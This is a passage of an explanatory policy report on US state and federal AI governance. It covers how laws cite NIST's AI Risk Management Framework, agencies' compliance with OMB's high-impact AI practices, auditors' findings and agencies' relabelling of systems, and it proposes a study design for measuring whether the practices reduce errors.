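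The Act does not define substantial compliance, and NIST does not certify suppliers. A supplier that carried out 60 well-chosen actions from the Profile's 212 might have a better claim to substantial compliance than one that carried out 150 easy ones, and a court would have to decide. The safest course is for a supplier to record which actions it rejected and why.

The defence has little to do with a system's accuracy. If the summariser misread translated records twice as often as other records, the supplier would probably not have violated the Act, because a violation requires intent and unequal results alone are not enough to prove it. A maximum error rate in the agency's contract would help claimants more.

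### Colorado and California

Colorado's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 relied on NIST more heavily. It required companies to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination by AI that was a substantial factor in important decisions, such as those about jobs, loans and essential government services. Companies that deployed such systems had to have a risk management programme, and the Act named the latest version of the AI RMF as one standard for judging whether the programme was reasonable. A company that found and corrected a violation could also use compliance with the framework as part of its defence.

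The Act never took effect. Legislators postponed it from February to June 2026, then replaced it in May 2026 with a narrower law, Senate Bill 26-189, which takes effect in January 2027. The new law focuses on telling people about automated decisions, explaining unfavourable ones and offering human review. It drops the required risk management programme, and with it the AI RMF's role. Notice and an explanation may be more useful to a claimant than a programme they would never see, but neither requires a company to test its system before using it.

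California sets its rules for generative AI through purchasing. Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of September 2023 told state departments to write guidelines on generative AI that built on the AI RMF, and the state issued them in March 2024. Before buying generative AI, an agency must define the problem it wants to solve, assess the risk and plan how to test and monitor the product. Suppliers must disclose generative AI in what they sell.

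The guidelines also cover "incidental" purchases, in which generative AI comes as a feature of another product. This is useful because a benefits office might buy document software one year and find a summary button added the next, and without such a rule nobody would assess the new feature. A separate California law, Senate Bill 896, requires agencies to disclose when generative AI communicates directly with people about benefits. It probably doesn't cover a draft that only an official reads.

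State rules also face federal opposition. GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight* reports that President Trump's executive order of December 2025 seeks to limit states' authority to regulate AI. The order requested a proposal for a national law that would override many state laws, but not those on states' own purchasing and use of AI. Rules like California's and Senate Bill 1964 are therefore less likely to be overridden than general regulation of companies.

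### When a law cites a document that NIST is rewriting

NIST is revising the AI RMF, partly to remove subjects that the White House dislikes. How the revision affects rules that cite the framework depends on how each rule words the citation.

| Rule | Document it cites | Version | Effect of a revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas SB 1964 | AI RMF | 1.0 | Texas keeps the 2023 text as its benchmark until legislators change it. |
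| Texas HB 149 | Generative AI Profile | Most recent | The conditions for the defence change when NIST publishes. |
| Colorado's 2024 Act | AI RMF | Latest | None, because the state has replaced the Act. |
| Directive 505 | October 2024 framework | The original | The White House has rescinded the framework, so part of the directive has nothing to refer to. |

A fixed version gives certainty, because a Texas agency knows which text its rules must match and a change in federal policy can't alter that text. The drawback is that the text becomes outdated. If NIST adds useful guidance on agents in version 2.0, Texas can adopt it only through its own rules. Suppliers that follow the new version may also have to show that they still meet the old one.

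Citing the latest version avoids this problem but lets NIST change a law's effect without a vote by the legislature. Texas legislators voted for a defence based on the Profile as it stood in 2025. If NIST deleted half of the suggested actions, the defence would become easier to claim. If it added demanding ones, a supplier that had qualified could lose the defence on the day of publication, because the Act provides no transition period. Courts in some states also object when a legislature adopts an outside body's future changes in advance. House Bill 149 reduces these risks by accepting other recognised frameworks, so a supplier could turn to an international standard such as ISO/IEC 42001.

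Even renaming the Profile could create a problem for defendants, because House Bill 149 quotes its full title. That title includes the words "Artificial Intelligence", which federal agencies are now replacing with "Super Intelligence". A judge would probably accept a renamed Profile as the most recent version, but a defendant might have to argue for that reading.

An agency can avoid most of this by writing the requirement itself into its rules and contracts and citing NIST's document only as the source. For example, a contract can say "Every statement about the claimant must link to the page that supports it" instead of "The supplier must comply with Measure 2.5", which NIST could change. If a statute requires the agency to cite the framework, the agency should record the version and date it relied on and keep a copy, because NIST may not keep the old text online.

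## Have agencies complied, and has it made their systems safer?

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to apply M-25-21's seven minimum practices to their high-impact AI or stop using it. Some met the deadline, at least on paper, while others relabelled systems or published nothing. There isn't yet enough public evidence to tell whether compliance has led to fewer wrong decisions.

### What agencies reported in April

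FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* is based on questions to 28 agencies and on their annual inventories of AI uses. Several agencies had just added details about risk management to their inventories.

| Agency | High-impact AI | Position after the deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs (VA) | 90 deployed uses, including tools that help review colonoscopies and breast exams | VA filled in all nine compliance fields. It retired four other deployed uses or moved them back to pre-deployment. |
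| Labor | One use, which removes personal details | Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that fell short. |
| NASA | One use | Monitoring procedures were unfinished, and nobody had completed an independent review. |
| State | Two uses, after it retired a third | State had carried out some of the practices but gave no information about appeals. |
| Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | One deployed use | It did not yet meet all the requirements. EPA had also moved a records system out of the category. |
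| Energy | No deployed uses, after it relabelled two | The practices no longer applied to the two relabelled uses. |
| General Services Administration (GSA) | Unknown, because its inventory does not sort uses by risk | GSA said it had not had to stop any use. |
| Homeland Security (DHS), Justice, Health and Human Services, Commerce, Transportation | No updated figures | They had posted no updated inventory and did not reply. |

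VA's result matters most because VA accounted for 215 of the 445 high-impact uses that agencies reported for 2025, according to Government Executive (2026). Those 215 include systems that VA was still developing or testing. One entry, "Summarization of Clinical Data", sounds much like the case-file summariser.

A completed inventory field is weaker evidence than the test report behind it, and an agency's general assurance is weaker still. A NASA spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but NASA's own inventory listed the independent review as incomplete. M-25-21 requires that review as part of the impact assessment, so NASA had apparently not met the requirement.

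The State Department's missing information is harder to interpret because OMB requires appeals only "when appropriate". A blank field could mean that State judged an appeal inappropriate or that it had not set one up.

Across the government, the records for more than 85% of the high-impact uses deployed in 2025 lacked some required information about risk, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Brookings published that figure on 15 April, so it may not reflect the details that VA and others had just added.

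DHS's silence was the most serious because its high-impact uses include Mobile Fortify, an app that officers use to photograph people and check their faces against a database. A partial government shutdown had limited DHS's work for more than 50 days. But OMB had given agencies a year's notice, and Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology pointed out that agencies had been working on similar practices since March 2024.

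### What auditors found later

Inspectors general and GAO have since looked behind some of the entries.

In April, the Small Business Administration (SBA) was among the agencies that had identified no high-impact AI. Its inspector general found in September that SBA had no process for identifying it (Bracken, 2026, *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*). SBA also had not convened its AI governance board.

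The inspector general also examined a pilot for detecting fraud in pandemic loans, which SBA had left out of its inventory. The inspector general considered the pilot high-impact, but SBA managers disagreed, even though the model could flag loans as fraudulent. Fraud detection is on OMB's list of presumed high-impact uses, so the managers at least needed to put their reasons in writing. Accepting the label would not necessarily have subjected the pilot to the required practices, because SBA's Chief AI Officer could have certified it as exempt.

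SBA accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations. MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns* reports that SBA published no inventory from 2021 through 2024 and posted its first only in March 2026.

Internal Revenue Service (IRS) staff told auditors that they had checked the quality of the data behind their AI. *Data documentation for IRS's AI use cases is lacking, watchdog finds* (Bracken, 2026) reports that the auditors looked at five uses and found test documents for only one. Five uses are too few to give a reliable rate for the whole agency, and the staff may well have done the checks. But without records, nobody can review those checks, and the IRS can't repeat them when the data change.

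The IRS also told the auditors it would complete impact assessments for its deployed high-impact AI by November 2026. This implies some of these systems had run for months after the deadline without a finished assessment. GAO found that 65 of the 126 uses in the IRS's June 2025 inventory were either too sensitive to publish or exempt as research, so outsiders could not have spotted missing assessments for much of the agency's AI.

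Even a complete inventory entry may leave out the most important fact, which is how well the tool works. *GAO Finds Required Information in DHS AI Inventory; Oversight Questions Remain* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that GAO found in February that DHS's January inventory contained the required information. The article adds that the entries give little detail about how well immigration enforcement tools perform. Someone whom Mobile Fortify misidentified would learn from the inventory that the app exists, but probably not how often it misidentifies people.

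The Defense Department does not have to publish an inventory, but its officials told GAO it had 378 AI uses as of February 2026. In October, GAO recommended that the department's AI office define roles in the forum that handles responsible-AI problems and fill gaps in the office's workforce. GAO also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier AI recommendations, which suggests GAO doubts another request would be enough.

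Agencies' AI records have long been poor. In an earlier review of 20 agencies' inventories, GAO found that only five gave comprehensive information for every use. *Who Governs Government AI?* (Langevin, 2026) cites a 2023 study that could verify fewer than 40% of the actions required under the main federal AI policies. Agencies now have far more to track. GAO's *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) reports that generative AI uses at 11 agencies rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024.

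They also have fewer people to do it. Langevin, writing for the Federation of American Scientists, notes that 317,000 federal workers left in 2025 and that the government cut whole digital teams. *Inspectors general are conducting fewer oversight reports after 18 months of upheaval* (Newhouse, 2026) finds that the auditors have lost staff too. The average inspector general's office in a Cabinet department has shrunk by 19% since the end of 2024, and these offices are producing fewer oversight reports. A fall in critical audits over the next few years would therefore be poor evidence that agencies had improved.

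The Center for Democracy & Technology (2026) described the first year of OMB's guidance as "progress on paper, but gaps in practice". The September audits support that description, though they cover only two agencies.

### Is reclassification evasion?

An agency that moves a system out of the high-impact category no longer has to apply the practices to it. An agency that does this near a deadline may be evading the practices or correcting a mistake. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, and a deadline makes officials read the definition carefully, perhaps for the first time.

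The Department of Energy has a good case for relabelling its two uses, Copilot Studio and Copilot for Microsoft 365 at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. These are general office tools, and whether their output is a principal basis for a decision depends on how someone uses them. Tidying the minutes of a meeting is not high-impact, but summarising an employee's disciplinary file before a dismissal could be. OMB lets agencies report off-the-shelf AI collectively because it considers it impracticable to list every instance separately. The danger is that a collective entry marking Copilot as not high-impact could also cover uses like the disciplinary summary.

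EPA's change is harder to judge. A system that only files documents would rarely be a principal basis for a decision. The label matters more if the system also determines which records the public can see.

Some of the Justice Department's changes deserve more suspicion. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of those that agencies had flagged as risky in 2024, 175 kept a high-impact label and 32 lost it. Eight other uses gained one. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement tools at the Justice Department, and the downgraded uses included software that triages threats at FBI field offices. Suppose an office receives 1,000 tips and has time to read only the 100 that the software ranks highest. The ranking then in effect determines which 900 tips go unread, and no official has given an independent reason for ignoring them.

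In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency reasoned that the output was not "the principal basis" for a decision, as Brookings words it. M-25-21 says "a principal basis". If agencies did require the output to be the one main basis, they applied a narrower test than OMB wrote and excluded systems that the memo covers.

High-impact uses fell from 16.5% of the inventory in 2024 to 12.3% in 2025, and widespread relabelling is only one possible explanation. NASA went from 18 reported uses to 425, mostly by listing research projects it had previously left out, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Hardly any of them were high-impact. Without NASA, the 2025 share would be about 14%, so its reporting explains a good part of the fall. OMB had also narrowed its definition of high-impact, so some systems should have dropped out.

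Agencies listed another 110 uses that were presumed high-impact but that they decided, on examination, were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, the Brookings fellow who analysed the inventories, told FedScoop that many agencies relied on the "principal basis" test. Wirtschafter considers the test "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist at Haverford College who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, thinks the wording confuses some officials and gives others a loophole.

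On this evidence, agencies have both corrected labels and avoided rules, but the totals don't show how much of each occurred. The SBA's fraud pilot is the clearest case of a doubtful label, because an independent inspector examined the use and disagreed with the agency. OMB could test the other 110 in a similar way by giving their descriptions, without the original labels, to two reviewers from other agencies and asking each to classify them. If the reviewers called 60 of the 110 high-impact, it would be hard to attribute the original labels to honest differences of opinion.

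### Why waivers are rare

If the practices were too demanding for ordinary government work, Chief AI Officers would probably waive them often, but FedScoop found that most agencies did not mention waivers, and it described only one in use. That waiver removes the independent review requirement for a Los Alamos National Laboratory tool that searches documents for lessons from past work. However, the Department of Energy lists the tool as not high-impact, in which case it needed no waiver.

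Waivers are probably rare because they require a written finding and yearly renewal, which makes them the most troublesome way to avoid a practice. Deciding that a use is not high-impact takes less work, and an agency that leaves a field blank has so far faced no visible penalty. The gaps at NASA, EPA and the IRS make it unlikely that agencies need few waivers because the practices are easy to meet.

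According to Langevin, the Department of Labor and the Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency, which supervises offenders in Washington, DC, said in their compliance plans that they did not expect to issue waivers. The supervision agency was still writing its waiver procedure.

A rise in waivers would not necessarily be bad news, because a waiver identifies the system, the missing practice and the official responsible. The public learns less when an agency changes a system's label. Anex-Ries expects more waivers as agencies refine their approach and considers them worth watching.

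### Does following the guidance reduce errors?

NIST wrote in the AI RMF that it would evaluate the framework's effectiveness in future work, including ways to measure "bottom-line improvements" in how trustworthy systems are. It planned to develop these measures with the AI community and share the results. Nearly four years later, no such results are publicly known.

The same section lists benefits that users should expect, including better processes for governing AI, explicit decisions about whether to deploy a system, and more capacity for testing. An agency could gain all of these without its drafts becoming more accurate.

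The experiments on human oversight suggest that some measures the guidance encourages can help, though trained reviewers still missed errors. The results depend on how an organisation carries out a measure, and an inventory field that records only whether it did so doesn't include that information.

No published study appears to have compared error rates in government systems that follow the AI RMF with those in similar systems that don't. Companies that sell compliance software publish figures on how widely organisations have adopted the framework and how much money it saves. Figures that come only from these companies are marketing, and they don't measure how often decisions are wrong.

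The best sign that the requirements had an effect is that some agencies stopped using systems. VA withdrew four high-impact uses from deployment, and Labor reported pausing or discontinuing uses that did not meet the standards. If these systems were making serious mistakes, the deadline protected people from them. But no error rates are public, so the departments may equally have withdrawn sound systems because the paperwork was late.

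Agencies often lack data on results even for simpler services. MeriTalk reports an audit of the IRS's live chat service, which recorded 635,684 chats in 2023 and 2024 and classified 290,181 (46%) as resolved. The auditors could not establish the true rate because the data were too poor, and the IRS had not surveyed taxpayers after a chat since September 2022. Without reliable data on whether it answers taxpayers' questions, an agency would struggle to measure whether an AI safeguard improved the answers.

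### Critics and defenders

Critics of this approach mainly complain that the rules are vague, agencies assess themselves, there is no pass mark, and the work can turn into box-ticking.

Friedler's objection to "principal basis" is an example of the first. AI in government usually informs a person, and it "can be really hard to tell" how much the AI influenced the decision. Friedler would ask whether the AI is part of the decision-making process, which is easier to answer. But that test would also cover many minor tools, including the search box an official uses to find a regulation. Agencies that struggled to document 445 uses would have to document many more, which could leave them less time for the dangerous ones.

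Defenders value the flexibility because a tool that reads breast scans and one that drafts benefit findings cause different kinds of harm and so need different tests. Langevin accepts this argument for the content of a risk assessment but not for the procedure. Agencies have no comparable reason to differ over who can grant a waiver or what evidence they must keep. That distinction seems right, and the IRS audit supports it. The four uses without test documents needed a common rule requiring someone to document the tests, though not a common error rate.

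Self-assessment is hard to avoid because an agency knows its own files and staff better than OMB does. It is much safer when an outsider checks a sample, as the SBA and IRS inspectors did. But these checks are weaker because agencies haven't set pass marks. An inspector can report that a test is missing, but can't easily report that a system failed a test if the agency never defined failure.

The complaint about box-ticking is partly about what agencies publish. Friedler told FedScoop that VA had described its protections for veterans in more detail in the 2024 inventory than in the 2025 one. VA may still apply the same care, as Friedler acknowledges, but the public has less reason to believe it. Green warned that human review can make a flawed tool look legitimate when the safeguard exists only on paper, and a completed form can do the same.

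Defenders also point to a shared vocabulary and to continuity. Anex-Ries notes that the Trump administration kept many of the Biden administration's practices, and takes this as a sign that support for them crosses party lines. Continuity also meant that an agency that began testing its systems in 2024 did not have to start again in 2025. Because OMB's memo names an impact assessment and lists what belongs in it, an auditor can ask for one and report if it doesn't exist. This makes agencies more accountable, but it helps a claimant only if the agency then corrects the system.

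### A study that would answer the question

An agency with a system like the summariser could start with findings it has already signed. It would draw random samples from before and after it adopted the practices, then have experienced officials reread the files and count material errors without knowing which period each finding came from. The agency should separate the two periods by the date each office actually changed its work, which may be well before or after 3 April.

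The samples have to be large. For an 80% chance of detecting a real change at the usual 5% significance level, the number of files needed in each period is roughly:

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the error rates before and after. To detect a drop in errors from 3% to 2%, the agency would need about 3,800 files from each period. At two hours a file, rereading all 7,600 would take 15,200 hours, about a tenth of the time the summariser might save in a year. To detect a smaller drop, from 2% to 1.8%, the agency would need about 73,000 files from each period, which is more than most programmes could reread.

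Simply comparing the two periods could also overstate the effect of the practices if something else improved the system at the same time. Suppose the error rate fell from 3% to 2%, but the supplier installed a better model in the same month. The agency should look at similar offices that got the new model but had not yet adopted the practices. If their error rate fell from 3% to 2.4%, the model probably accounts for 0.6 percentage points of the improvement and the practices for the other 0.4. Agencies that missed the deadline could provide this comparison.

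Appeals are easier to study because agencies already record the results, but the reversal rate can mislead. Suppose 10,000 claimants appealed in the year before the practices began and 3,000 won, a rate of 30%. The agency then starts telling people that a model drafted their findings, and the next year 14,000 appeal and 3,500 win. The rate falls to 25%, but the number of reversals rises by 500. Neither change shows whether first decisions got better or worse, because more people who were wrongly denied may have appealed. Some reversals also result from new medical evidence rather than an error by the first official, and hardly anyone appeals a benefit wrongly granted. Reversals are useful mainly if the agency records the reason for each one and compares them with the reread files.

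A randomised trial would be more convincing. An agency can't lawfully withhold a required practice from half its offices, but it can randomise the details that OMB leaves open. For example, half the offices could train officials with a standard course and the other half with planted errors, or half could show officials the draft first and the other half the medical reports first. After six months, the agency would compare wrong findings in the two groups. It would need more files than the formula gives, because cases from the same office tend to be similar.

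An inspector general or GAO would be a better judge of the results than the office that runs the system. Whoever judges them, the agency has to keep its original drafts, signed findings and model versions from now on. If four in five systems have no test records, as in the small IRS sample, most agencies will be unable to reconstruct their error rates from before the rules applied.
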